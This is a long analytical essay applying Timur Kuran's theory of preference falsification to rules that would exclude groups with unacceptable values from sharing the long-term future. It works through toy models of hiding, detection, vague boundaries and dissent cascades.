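# Preference Falsification Under Rules That Exclude Unacceptable Values

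## What preference falsification is and where exclusion rules come in

Preference falsification means declaring a preference that differs from one's private preference because of perceived social pressure. The economist and political scientist Timur Kuran coined the term in 1987 to explain how a policy that most people dislike can look popular. His examples include communist Eastern Europe and the Indian caste system. People might also falsify their preferences under proposals to share the long-term future among rival value systems while excluding those that seem too abhorrent.

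Suppose a hundred groups are about to agree on how to divide the resources of distant star systems. Each will get a share, and a vote on common matters, provided that it holds none of the values on a forbidden list. One entry on the list is the belief that suffering can be good in itself. A religious community among the groups believes this about the guilty. It thinks that someone who has done a great wrong ought to suffer for it, even if the suffering deters nobody and reforms nobody. (Kant defended a version of this view, so the community need not be sadistic.) The agreement bans punishment of this kind, and the community would obey the ban, as it would obey every other term about conduct. But it must first state on a form whether it believes that suffering can be good in itself. If it writes "yes", it loses its share and its vote. It could instead leave the line blank and hope to be admitted,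 or falsely write "no".

An *exclusion rule*, like the one behind this form, denies a share of resources or a say in decisions to groups whose values the rule-makers judge unacceptable. The community's *private values* are what it wants and would say it wants if the answer had no consequences. Its *declared values* are what it publicly says or shows it wants.

### Kuran's term and its neighbours

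These two definitions apply Kuran's distinction between private and public preferences to groups instead of persons. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes a passage in which Kuran defines a person's private preference as what he would express "in the absence of social pressures" and his public preference as the one he ends up conveying to others. He falsifies his preference when he picks a public preference that differs from his private one.

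Some kinds of concealment fall outside the definition. Someone who withholds a view is *self-censoring*, which Kuran treats as passive, whereas falsification is a performance. The community self-censors if it leaves the line blank and falsifies if it writes "no". (If the form counted a blank as a "yes", the community could not withhold its view by leaving the line blank.) A doctor who keeps bad news from a dying patient tells a charitable lie, but he does not falsify a preference because he is not hiding a wish of his own.

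A voter who likes candidate A best may vote strategically for B because A cannot win. Kuran does not count this as preference falsification, since nobody watches the voter in the booth and there is no social reaction to manage. The community's case is different because somebody reads the form and reacts to it, even though the community faces a rule rather than a shaming crowd and uses that rule to its advantage. Kuran's theory covers official reactions as well as the disapproval of neighbours. Cass Sunstein noted in his New Republic review of Kuran's book that the most powerful pressures can come from government, which may take a person's life or property. Losing a share of the stars for a wrong answer seems to be the same kind of pressure.

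A bare "no" may not convince anyone. The community might have to explain away its old sermons, or produce arguments against retribution that it thinks are bad. Kuran calls this *knowledge falsification*, which means misstating what one knows or believes, usually to make a falsified preference credible. When many people falsify their preferences and knowledge at once, *private opinion*, the distribution of private preferences in a society, comes to differ from *public opinion*, the distribution of declared ones. Everyday English uses "public opinion" for both.

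Kuran set out the idea in "Chameleon Voters and Public Choice" (1987). In April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, he extended it to revolutions that took the world by surprise. He presented the full theory in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), with case studies of East European communism, caste in India, and racial inequality and related policies in the United States. In one episode that Sunstein retells, the Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak as an enemy of the state for writing *Doctor Zhivago*, though its members widely admired both him and the novel.

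Sunstein liked the book but thought it too quick to call private preferences true and public ones false. Private views are also shaped by family, neighbours and whatever people happen to be saying. If a man is ashamed of his own racism, what he says aloud may be closer to his considered opinion than what he feels. This objection is fair, and it limits what anyone can conclude just from a gap between private and public views. If the religious community were half ashamed of its belief in retribution, its "no" would be partly sincere. But in the case as described, the community feels no shame about the belief. It thinks the belief is right and would say so if it could do so without being penalised.

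### The long reflection and moral trade

Exclusion rules matter most where a decision is large and hard to reverse. Two proposals from recent moral philosophy have this character.

The *long reflection* is a proposed long, safe period of moral inquiry before humanity makes irreversible decisions about its future. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's scheme, in which humanity first reaches a state where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and only then works to achieve its potential. The motive is moral uncertainty. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant and cared a great deal about ethics but still defended slavery. People today probably hold some equally bad view without noticing, and it would be bad to spread that view across the galaxy.

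Early estimates of how long the long reflection would take, collected by MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, differ by orders of magnitude. Ord guesses "centuries (or more)". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, gives perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years in one interview, and suggested a million years in another. He reasons that humanity may last for billions of years, so 10,000 years is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. Ord adds that ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue meanwhile, and that people would need only enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each irreversible step.

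Critics doubt that anyone could run a long reflection without defeating its purpose. Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that small local choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than the coordination needed against nuclear war or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world, and if ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make a similar point about growth. At 3% a year, the economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for radical change would first have to block it, perhaps by banning space colonisation. But if the long reflection just means the kind of debate liberal societies have had for centuries,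 it is unclear what its proponents want to add.

The essay *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that although MacAskill's version of the long reflection would discourage lying, this is a very low bar, because people can also avoid a line of thought when they expect others to punish them for it.

Hanson's objection seems strongest against a reflection that freezes nearly everything, and much weaker against Ord's looser version. The question about hidden values remains either way, because even an agreement reached in an afternoon could have a list of forbidden values.

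*Moral trade* is an exchange that leaves the world better by the moral lights of each party. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and somewhat about poverty. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and thinks that animals do not matter morally. They make a deal: Paul stops eating meat, and Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul would not have given up meat for the animals' sake, but several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth it to him. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Either can end the deal at any time, and since they trust each other, they check up only by asking once a year. (Ord's formal definition is a little wider. It takes in any trade that differences in moral views make possible, including one where Victoria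 simply pays a stranger to stop eating meat.)

The same logic could work on a very large scale. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, describes a society in which most people want a utopia of a familiar kind and a minority want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. If the majority got the Milky Way and the minority got every other galaxy within reach, both would get nearly everything they hoped for. MacAskill has suggested a version that starts from equal shares, in which ten billion people each receive perhaps a thousand galaxies and can then trade. An exclusion rule would determine, before any trading began, who received galaxies at all.

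### Why exclude any values

The obvious problem with inclusiveness is that some values are terrible. Althaus argues in *David Althaus's Shortform* that some people's values may be incompatible with an excellent future even after idealisation, that is, after those people have thought long and carefully under good conditions. He writes that malevolence and ideological fanaticism may resist or corrupt a long reflection. A fanatic might regard giving up his beliefs as the greatest possible evil, and would then see no reason to take part in an inquiry that could change them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts the fanatic with the pure conqueror, who wants power but has no motive to inflict extreme and eternal suffering, and who would in principle be open to reflection.

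Trade raises a separate concern, because two parties can both be happy with a bargain that is terrible for someone else. Ord leaves the question of how to handle such bargains until the end of the paper. Threats are an even worse problem. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. On moral views that weigh bads more heavily than goods, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could destroy most of the value of the future. One could easily conclude that groups who enjoy cruelty should get no resources to threaten with, though Forethought's essay does not draw that conclusion when it discusses Alice and Bob.

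Stigma is sometimes deserved. Most people feel pressure not to defend Hitler, and Sunstein thought this pressure "should not be much mourned", because it reflects what people have learned and saves everyone a pointless discussion. But he thought it a serious loss when the same pressure silences reasonable views.

These are good reasons to want some exclusion rule, but weaker reasons to trust any particular list. In one of MacAskill's interviews, the interviewer supposed that people would deem some things impermissible before the long reflection began. Those people would be writing the list before the inquiry, which puts them in Aristotle's position. They may well be right about malevolence, but it is much less clear that they would be right about retribution.

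### Honest concealment and planned defection

Suppose two groups falsely write "no" on the form. One is the religious community, which takes its share and never punishes anyone in the forbidden way. The other takes its share and starts building torture chambers. The second group is a *planned defector*, because it always meant to break the terms and lied to get into a position to do so. The community is an *honest concealer*. "Honest" is a strained word for people who lie on a form, and they have broken any clause that requires truthful answers, but here it means that they will do what they promised to do.

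The argument from preference falsification concerns only the honest concealer. Planned defection is an enforcement problem, and its remedies are inspections, penalties and contracts that nobody can break. Forethought's essay suggests that superintelligent AI could one day make such contracts possible. If so, planned defection would be mostly pointless, but the community would have just as much reason to write "no" as before.

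A defender of exclusion can reply that the community now has a vote and may use it to loosen the ban on retributive punishment lawfully. Some people want an exclusion rule to prevent exactly that. For them, an honest concealer is not harmless, and a rule that admits one has partly failed. This seems right, so the harms of concealment have to be weighed against this benefit of exclusion as well as the prevention of cheating.

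### The steps of the argument

Kuran's theory is about individuals who face social pressure. Applying it to whole groups under a formal rule, in an agreement about the far future, is an inference with five steps, and a failure at any step weakens the later ones.

1. An honest group compares what it would lose through exclusion with what it costs to live with a false declaration. For some groups the loss from exclusion is larger, so they hide the value.

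2. Each group that hides makes the value look rarer and the next group more reluctant to speak. Everyone has a *threshold*, the share of others who must dissent openly before that person or group will do so. With enough silence the result can be *pluralistic ignorance*, a state in which most members of a group misjudge what most others privately think. Later generations may never hear the hidden view at all.

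3. Declared values become a poor guide to private ones. People looking for moral trades, or wondering how much support an agreement really has, then work from bad information.

4. Arguments disappear along with the values. The people who know a forbidden view best stop defending it, and their opponents stop having to answer it, which is awkward for a long reflection whose purpose is to find moral mistakes.

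5. Some exclusion rules cause more hiding than others. A rule against retributive punishment, with no question about belief, would let the religious community write "yes" and keep its share. It would also admit groups whose votes the authors of the forbidden list had reason to fear.

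## Why an honest group would hide its values

Whether the religious community writes a false "no" depends on how much it wants the share and the vote and how much it minds lying. Kuran's theory gives a way to compare those two motives.

### Kuran's three payoffs

Kuran assumes that people choosing what to say in public care about three kinds of utility, meaning how much something is worth to them. *Intrinsic utility* comes from the outcome itself, as when someone who wants cleaner rivers gets them. *Reputational utility* comes from how others respond to the preference they declare. *Expressive utility* comes from saying what they really think.

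Rasmusen (1996), in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies*, gives an example with policies numbered from 0 to 100. A person most wants society to choose 30, but would get the best reaction from others by declaring 70. If he cares little about his reputation, he declares 30. If he cares little about speaking his mind and doubts that he can affect the result, he declares 70. Usually he declares a number in between.

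Intrinsic utility has little effect on what a person chooses to say. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves it out of the formula because one citizen among millions has almost no effect on who governs and can treat the outcome as given. Ross and Wang (2025), in *Modelling conditionally respected social norms*, exclude it by definition, since they define intrinsic utility as whatever a person gains or loses from a social change regardless of what he says about it. For example, if a country turns against disposable plastic, investors in other kinds of packaging make money whatever they say about plastic, so the profit gives them no reason to say one thing rather than another.

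That leaves a trade-off between reputation and integrity. Let x be a person's private preference and y the one he declares, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In Kuran's 1989 model he chooses y to maximise

R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|),

where R is what he gains from being known to hold y, and N is what he gains from integrity. N is largest when y equals x and shrinks as they move apart, so a bigger lie costs more. Kuran uses this to explain why the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once during the revolution. Some held out at great risk even after he fell. In an earlier theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, integrity has no value, so people join the revolution as soon as joining pays, even if they think it an abomination. Kuran's version fits the holdouts better, although some of them may just have misjudged the danger.

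### From reputation to eligibility

Under an exclusion rule, a community has reason to hide its values to stay eligible for a share of the stars, as well as to protect its reputation. It may still care what its neighbours think, but the share is probably worth more to it than their good opinion.

The rule also gives the full reward to a group just inside the boundary and nothing to a group just outside it, whereas in ordinary life a slightly odd opinion usually gets a slightly cooler reception. Kuran's 1989 model has a sharp cutoff too, but in a different place. Anyone who backs neither the government nor the opposition gets no reputational reward, because political parties deal harshly with independent-minded rebels. A person who falsifies must therefore fully adopt one party's position. A group facing an exclusion rule only needs to move as far as the boundary, and if the rule-makers have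 written the boundary down, the group knows exactly how far that is. Most lies should then be small, and groups close to the boundary should find them easy to tell.

Having an institution set the prize also affects the incentive to hide. Elster's (1996) *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* distinguishes peer pressure from state coercion. In Kuran's model, the reward for supporting a side grows with the number of people who already support it, because supporters give one another company, help and a sense of importance. An official prize need not grow this way. If the admitted groups divide a fixed stock of resources, each new group shrinks everyone's share, so each group that hides its values makes hiding slightly less attractive to others. The prize alone then gives groups no reason to follow the crowd, though ordinary reputation may still do so. It also gives admitted groups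 a motive to inform on each other, because each expulsion leaves more for the rest.

Official and social pressure can be hard to separate in practice. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran gives the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition. The Inquisition set the penalty, but he also had to convince his neighbors.

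Finally, intrinsic utility matters again. Rasmusen complains that Kuran neglects the wish to influence decisions. He argues that people may vote in presidential elections only to express themselves, but that in smaller groups they know their speeches and votes may decide the matter. With only a hundred groups voting, the religious community's vote could be decisive. Its share would also pay for its temples and schools, even though the agreement bans the punishments it believes in, so lying about that one value would help it pursue all its others.

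The community's wish for influence can also lead it to be open about its values. If it thinks it could persuade the other groups to take retribution off the forbidden list, it has a reason to speak up before the list is final, because speaking up later would leave it arguing from outside without a vote.

### A hundred groups

The following example shows how these payoffs fit together, using numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Only the idea that bigger lies reduce the liar's payoff more comes from Kuran.

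A hundred groups are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 1, with the most objectionable values at 1. The rule allows declared values up to 0.7, so 70 groups can qualify honestly and the other 30 cannot. Inclusion adds 1 to a group's payoff, and insincerity subtracts 5 per unit of distance between its private and declared values. A group at 0.8 that declares 0.7 therefore loses 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 through insincerity.

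The smallest lie that avoids exclusion is to declare exactly 0.7. A group whose private value is x gains 1 from this lie and loses 5 × (x − 0.7), so it benefits from lying if x is below 0.9. About 20 groups hide at the boundary, and 10 stay openly outside it. An observer who believed the declarations would see many moderates at 0.7, no groups between 0.7 and 0.9, and ten extremists beyond that. The rule would look better targeted than it is, because the milder groups it was meant to exclude have hidden their values.

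If inclusion is worth 2 instead, even the group at the far end gains by lying, because the lie loses it only 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. All 30 groups then hide their values and nobody dissents openly, although no group's private values have changed.

Now suppose inspectors catch a hiding group 25% of the time, and a group they catch loses its place and receives a penalty of 0.4. With a prize of 1, hiding brings in an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.65 before the cost of insincerity. Hiding is then worthwhile for a group whose lie is no larger than 0.13, so about 13 groups hide. If the prize rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the average rises to 1.4 and about 28 groups hide.

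| Value of inclusion | Chance of detection | Penalty | Groups that hide | Groups openly outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | none | none | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.4 | 13 | 17 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.4 | 28 | 2 |

When the stakes are larger, fewer groups dissent openly. *Opinion Expressions under Social Sanctions* presents a similar model, which borrows from Kuran's, in which whether people speak depends partly on how intense the sanctions are and how much they lose by staying silent. If nearly every group at the founding of an agreement declares acceptable values, this may just mean that groups have a lot to gain by joining.

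Heavier penalties would help, but with a 25% chance of detection, the penalty must reach three times the value of inclusion before every outsider stops hiding. If inclusion brings a share of the stars, it is hard to think of anything an institution could take from a group that is worth three times as much.

Inspectors also can't identify a group's values by watching what it does. Kuran (1990) points out in *Private and Public Preferences* that a man who joins a riot against the government shows only that he would rather riot than not. He may not want a new government, and may have joined because staying out was dangerous. Similarly, a group that signs the agreement and keeps every term shows only that it prefers this to exclusion, so the religious community would behave the same way as a group that finds retribution disgusting.

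Whether the lesson carries over to stakes as large as galaxies depends on how much a group values the prize compared with the burden of lying. The value a group places on the prize may not grow in proportion to the number of galaxies. A community that wants one quiet planet may value a thousand galaxies hardly more than one, while a community that wants to save as many souls as possible would value every extra galaxy. The lie may also become more burdensome if it has to last for centuries and each generation of children has to learn to keep it. Very large prizes seem likely to make some groups hide their values when smaller prizes would not, but the claim that nearly all groups would do so is a guess.

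### Vague rules and groups that would qualify

In the example, the 70 groups inside the boundary have no reason to hide their values. This changes if the rule is vague. Suppose it excludes "groups that are indifferent to suffering", and a panel identifies these groups by what they have said on other subjects. A group with acceptable values might then keep quiet about an opinion that could make it look indifferent.

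Golman (2021), in *Acceptable Discourse*, builds a theory of social pressure on this problem. He argues that people care about each other's opinions because opinions signal values. But the signal is noisy, since an opinion also depends on beliefs about facts. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American might have opposed the war because he doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, or because he was hostile to America. Other people could not easily tell which. Many patriotic Americans who doubted that the weapons existed therefore found it hard to say so.

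*Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2020), the version of the paper that sets out the full model, has an example closer to the religious community. Someone may defend the rights of accused criminals because he thinks courts often convict innocent people, or because he sympathises with criminals more than with victims. Nobody wants to look like the second kind of person, so he needs to be quite sure of his facts before he speaks.

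Under the vague rule, the opposite opinion would look suspicious. A secular group might hate all suffering but believe that harsh prisons prevent murders. Its values would be fine by any reasonable standard. But if it defended harsh prisons in public, the panel might mistake it for a group that does not mind suffering.

The group looks worse when other decent groups that share its view stay silent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten of the hundred groups are indifferent to suffering and favour harsh prisons, and that thirty others favour them only because of the murders. If all forty speak, a panel that knows these figures will conclude that a defender of harsh prisons has a 75% chance of having good values. If the ten still speak but only five of the thirty dare to, the chance falls to 5 in 15, or 33%.

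Golman shows that this can end with everybody conforming. In his notation, α is the share of the population with good values. The function g gives the worth of esteem, which rises with the audience's estimate of the chance that a speaker has good values. The function h gives the worth of voicing an opinion, which rises with the speaker's confidence in it, and λ is the weight people put on speaking their minds. Universal conformity can last if

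g(α) − g(0) ≥ λ[h(1) − h(0)].

The left side is what a dissenter would lose. When everyone voices the popular opinion, the audience learns nothing from it and credits each speaker with the average, α. The audience assumes that anyone who dissents has bad values. The right side is what someone certain of the unpopular opinion would gain by voicing it. Golman is describing a loss of esteem, but under an exclusion rule a dissenter would also lose the share and the vote, which makes universal conformity easier to sustain.

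The same population can often settle into a more tolerant pattern, in which people who are confident enough of the unpopular opinion voice it and the audience cannot be sure why. Golman proves that in stable patterns of this kind, the pressure to conform is weaker when more people have good values. If only two of the hundred groups were indifferent to suffering, a defender of harsh prisons would have a 94% chance of having good values if every decent group that favored harsh prisons said so, and a 71% chance if only five did. Fear that the agreement is full of terrible groups would therefore strongly discourage decent ones from speaking, even if the fear were mistaken. Groups whose values everybody already knows would be safe, so a charity with a long record of relieving pain could defend harsh prisons when a new and obscure group could not.

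Golman assumes an audience that reasons perfectly about probabilities, but he admits that real people find such inferences difficult. A real panel might be more forgiving than this audience, or much less. Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, gives a reason to expect a less forgiving panel, which is that when several audiences hear the same words, the harshest one determines the speaker's risk. If a single objection were enough to exclude a group, every group would have to write for the panel's most suspicious member.

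Loury thinks a sincere speaker weighs the chance of persuading anyone against the damage of being misread. He thinks scholars, for example, fear being classed as the wrong kind of person much more than being wrong. The cautious, empirically minded people in the middle go quiet first. Those who keep talking are either safe from punishment or have already rejected the audience's morals. The result resembles the case of the ten extremists left outside the sharp boundary at 0.7, except that many of the people who go quiet in Loury's account have acceptable values. He does not measure how often this happens.

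The earlier example can show when a vague limit leads groups that would qualify to hide their values. The prize is still 1, but there are no inspectors, and everyone knows that the panel will draw the line somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75, with every point equally likely. Within this range, lowering a declaration by 0.01 raises a group's chance of inclusion by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1, while the added insincerity takes away only 0.05. So every group from 0.65 to about 0.85 declares 0.65. That makes 20 hidden groups, as before, but five of them were within the old limit of 0.7 and used to declare their values honestly.

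A vaguer line can reduce hiding when the prize is small but increase it when the prize is large. If the line could fall anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the same small lie would raise the chance of inclusion by only 2.5 points. The benefit would not outweigh the downside of lying, so nobody would hide. With a prize of 3, the benefit would again outweigh the downside, and all 50 groups above 0.5 would hide, including 20 that the sharp rule would have admitted.

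Even a precise rule can become vague when someone tries to enforce it. Inspectors looking for communities that secretly believe in retribution will treat other opinions, such as support for harsh prisons, as clues. Real believers in retribution would make this worse by hiding behind the argument about preventing murders. Golman describes the same problem with affirmative action. Racists who oppose it have a reason to say that minorities no longer face discrimination, whether or not they believe this, so the claim becomes suspect even when an egalitarian makes it honestly. Inspection in the hundred-group example cut the number of hidden groups from 20 to 13, but the example left out this harm to everyone else.

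### Leaders, factions and what a group believes

A group has no single mind, so it is unclear whose wishes count as its private values. Kuran's 1989 paper treats a person's private preference as the position the person would take in a secret ballot. By extension, a group's private values could be whatever its members would decide by their usual procedure if they voted secretly and outsiders never learned the result. The group falsifies its values when its representatives tell outsiders something else in order to stay eligible.

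On this definition, the people who choose to lie may not be the ones who bear the burden. The leaders of the religious community might control its share and cast its vote, while devout members have to take down inscriptions and teach their children what not to say. Such leaders could choose to lie even if the community as a whole would be worse off. Leaders who owe their authority to the doctrine may instead refuse a lie that most members would gladly accept.

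Suppose a community is divided, with 60% believing in retribution and 40% not. An official "no" misstates the majority's view, but the minority sincerely means it. The minority may be delighted with the answer and later quote it in arguments about what the community stands for. A declaration made for outsiders could then change the balance of power within the community.

Members also put pressure on one another. In The New Republic, Sunstein recounts Kuran's study of the Indian caste system, in which even low castes punished their own members for expressing resentment of the system. A dissenting group could in theory have founded a colony without castes, but the threat of ostracism kept people from joining until success looked likely, so no colony formed. Kuran's *Ethnic norms and their transformation through reputational cascades* describes how members of an ethnic group punish each other's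 lapses partly to establish their own credentials.

A group's open declaration of its values may therefore be false even if no one lies on the form. Perhaps most members of the religious community privately doubt the doctrine of retribution but profess it to avoid losing friends. Its leaders, hearing only professions of faith, honestly write "yes". The rule then excludes the community for a value that few of its members hold. Rule-makers who consider only groups that lie to get in would overlook this case.

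One person can keep a secret alone, but a large community needs thousands of members to keep it, and any of them might talk to an inspector after a quarrel. Hiding should therefore get harder as a group grows, though the hundred-group example treats it as equally hard for every group. A large community might prefer an evasive statement that each member can interpret in their own way.

A group might also split instead of hiding its values. Rasmusen notes that Kuran only touches on how pressure groups form, and asks whether a group that supports a position of 100 should admit only people between 90 and 100 or everyone from 50 up. An exclusion rule would push groups towards narrower membership. If a community's members ranged from 0.6 to 0.8, those below 0.7 could leave and qualify without lying. But Kuran's account of caste suggests that leaving can be hard, and the moderates would leave behind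 people they might have persuaded.

### Do people mind lying enough?

The reviewers found Kuran's examples more convincing than his psychology. Frank (1996), one of the friendlier reviewers, argued in *The Political Economy of Preference Falsification* that most traditional economists could accept Kuran's model, though they might not have chosen it themselves. Rasmusen found expressive utility problematic because many people "do not care to express themselves in the slightest". If that is also true of groups, giving every group a cost of 5 per unit is badly wrong.

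Kuran told Mounk that falsifying a preference always has some cost, which varies "from context to context, from person to person", and that some people are more courageous than others. Ross and Wang describe people who put unusually high weight on expressive utility as activists or trend-setters, whose openness can start to break a general silence.

These differences strongly affect which groups get in. In the earlier example with a sharp boundary at 0.7, a prize of 1 and no inspectors, about 20 groups hid their values. Now half the groups are relaxed about lying, with a cost of 2.5 per unit, and half are scrupulous, with a cost of 10. Both halves are spread evenly along the scale. About 20 groups still hide, but they are a different set. All 15 relaxed outsiders hide, even at the far end of the scale, while only five scrupulous ones do. The rule now admits a relaxed group at 0.99 and turns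 away a scrupulous one at 0.82.

This seems a worse problem for exclusion rules than the original example. Kant defended retribution and also thought lying was always wrong. A strictly Kantian community would admit on the form that it believes in retribution and lose its share, while a less principled community with the same belief would deny it and keep its share. The rule would therefore favor dishonesty among the groups its designers trusted least.

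If some groups are more scrupulous than others, even a large prize may not make all of them hide their values. With a prize of 2, about 25 groups hide and five scrupulous ones stay outside, whereas all 30 hid when they were equally scrupulous. A larger prize would still reduce the number of visible dissenters, but a few would probably remain however large it became, because some groups may be unwilling to hide for any prize.

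Rasmusen also doubts that people who enjoy expressing themselves will express what they really want. If they enjoy being different, and everyone else wants 30, they might as well shout "100". Sunstein adds that some people enjoy defying convention so much that they see a bad reputation as a benefit. Some groups might therefore declare values more extreme than their own, perhaps to attract recruits, and end up outside a boundary that they privately respect. Visible dissent would then overstate some disagreements and hide others.

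Rasmusen also points out that people sometimes go along with others because they trust their judgment, as when a party at a Korean restaurant lets one person choose the dishes. If the religious community learned that the other 99 groups had all considered retribution and rejected it, it might sincerely begin to doubt its own view. Its "no" would then be a change of mind, though outsiders could not tell it from falsification. One should therefore expect fewer lies, and it would be a mistake to count every convenient conversion as one.

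In *The ever-shifting psychological foundations of democratic theory* (1998), the psychologist Philip Tetlock accepts that people often misrepresent their preferences under pressure and that this matters for polls and elections. But he does not think it is widespread enough to show that ordinary people lack the courage democracy needs. The argument about exclusion rules does not assume that most groups are cowards. In the first version of the example, only a fifth of them hid their values, and they did so for a far larger reward than most people ever get for staying silent. Tetlock's caution still applies to the size of the effect. If each unit of insincerity counted 20 against hiding instead of 5, only about five groups in a hundred would hide, and nobody knows which figure is more realistic for a whole community that has to deny its beliefs.

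## How one group's silence spreads to others and to later generations

In the hundred-group example, each group decided alone by comparing the prize with the burden of lying. Real groups would also watch one another. A community that thinks it is the only one to believe in retribution will be more afraid to speak than one that can see nine others that share the belief, and each community that stays silent leaves the others with fewer visible allies.

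### Kuran's ten people

Kuran modelled this kind of silence in *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe. As more people openly oppose a government, joining them becomes less dangerous, while the discomfort of pretending to support the government stays the same. A person reaches the threshold for joining them when the discomfort outweighs the danger.

Helbing, in *Mentos Regimes*, restates Kuran's example of a society of ten people. Their thresholds, counted in open dissenters, are

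0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10.

The first person speaks out whatever the others do. Everyone else needs to see at least two dissenters and can see only one, so nine people publicly support the government. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad experience with the authorities, and his threshold falls to 1. The sequence becomes

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10.

He joins the first dissenter. That makes two, which is enough for the person whose threshold is still 2. She makes three, which is enough for the next person, and so on until nine of the ten openly oppose the government. The tenth holds out because he would need to see ten dissenters and there are only nine other people. Eight people have changed sides, though only one of them likes the government less than before.

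The result depends on small differences in thresholds that nobody can see. If the third person's threshold had been 3 instead of 2, the same bad experience would have produced only two dissenters. Beforehand, the two societies would have looked identical, each with one dissenter and nine apparent loyalists.

The average level of discontent is also a poor predictor of revolt. If a hundred people all have a threshold of 1, meaning each will protest once one other person does, they are all eager to act but nobody goes first. If their thresholds run from 0 to 99, most are far more reluctant, yet all hundred end up protesting. In one of Kuran's 1989 diagrams, a fifth of the population wants exactly what the opposition wants, but nobody says so. He quotes a Russian revolutionary journal's remark that no village ever revolted "merely because it was hungry", and cites a study of France from 1830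 to 1960 that found no correlation between collective violence and mass discontent.

A cascade can also draw in people who privately like the government. Someone with a threshold of 8 may join because it has become risky to be among the last loyalists. The new near-unanimity of nine open dissenters may therefore be partly false too. People who join late have a reason to misrepresent their pasts. According to *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a summary of Kuran's article on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, they later portray themselves as long-standing opponents, which encourages still more people to switch.

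Before a cascade, each person's conformity helps keep others conforming. Helbing quotes the Czech dissident Václav Havel's description of a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. The greengrocer doesn't care about the workers of the world. He displays the sign to show his superiors and any informers that he is obedient, so that they will leave him in peace. But the sign also gives the shopkeeper next door one more reason to think that everybody complies. If every shopkeeper on the street reasons this way, they may all privately find the slogan ridiculous while each believes he is alone, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

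### Safety in numbers under an exclusion rule

This model doesn't necessarily apply to exclusion rules. An official prize for conforming, unlike social approval, can stay the same no matter how many groups dissent. If the rule-makers would expel thirty groups as readily as one, a group is no safer dissenting with others than alone, so it has no reason to wait for them.

Thresholds would come back if enforcement had limits. An agreement can easily do without one religious community, but it may not be able to do without twenty groups, especially if they control resources the others need or if the remaining groups would stop regarding the agreement as legitimate. In the version of the earlier example with a prize of 2, a cost of 5 per unit of insincerity and no inspectors, all 30 outsiders hid at the boundary. Now suppose that expulsion is certain for a lone dissenter, becomes steadily less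 likely as more groups dissent, and never happens once twenty do.

If nobody is speaking out, nobody starts, because even the most extreme group loses only 1.5 by lying and would lose 2 by being honest. The tipping point is ten groups. If eight spoke out together, the expected loss from honesty would fall to 1.2, but only about six groups would lose more than that by lying, so some of the eight would stop speaking out, and then the rest would too. If twelve spoke out, the expected loss would fall to 0.8, and about fourteen groups would lose more than that by lying. Fourteen would then become eighteen, then twenty-six, then all thirty.

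With a prize of 1, the ten most extreme groups speak immediately, since lying is worse for them than exclusion. With ten dissenters, the chance of exclusion falls to 50%, so ten more groups speak, and the last ten then have nothing to fear. In this example, the smaller prize leads to an open argument at the start, while the larger prize leads to silence that could later end all at once.

The model in Kuran's 1989 paper has the same structure, with two stable states and an unstable point between them. He defines *revolutionary potential* as the size of the possible shift minus the jump in expected opposition needed to start it, both as fractions of the largest possible shift. In one of his diagrams, opposition could go from nothing to 80%, but only if people first came to expect more than 50%, so the potential is 0.3. In another, it could go from nothing to 100% after a jump of 20%, so the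 potential is 0.8. Both societies look calm before the shift. Among the thirty hidden groups with a prize of 2, a jump of one third could set off a complete shift, so the potential is about 0.67.

Which groups speak first may also matter. Helbing describes the political scientist Susanne Lohmann's theory that onlookers learn less from extremists, who would protest almost regardless of the consequences, than from ordinary people. In the hundred-group example, the groups with the most objectionable values speak first because their lies are the largest. A moderate group at 0.75 that is hiding its values would learn little from a group at 0.99 speaking, and might worry about being associated with it. This should make cascades rarer than the simple arithmetic implies. Helbing adds that extreme acts have nonetheless set off large movements, as when the Tunisian street vendor Mohamed Bouazizi set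 himself on fire.

The timing of disclosure matters more for a permanent agreement than for a government, because people who overthrow a government late can still replace it, but nobody may be able to change the agreement's terms. Suppose the thirty groups' shares become irrevocable on the day they sign. The next day, nobody has anything to lose by speaking, and the religious community discovers that the other twenty-nine groups were also hiding values. If a dozen of the groups had known this a week earlier, they could have spoken up together and perhaps changed the forbidden list.

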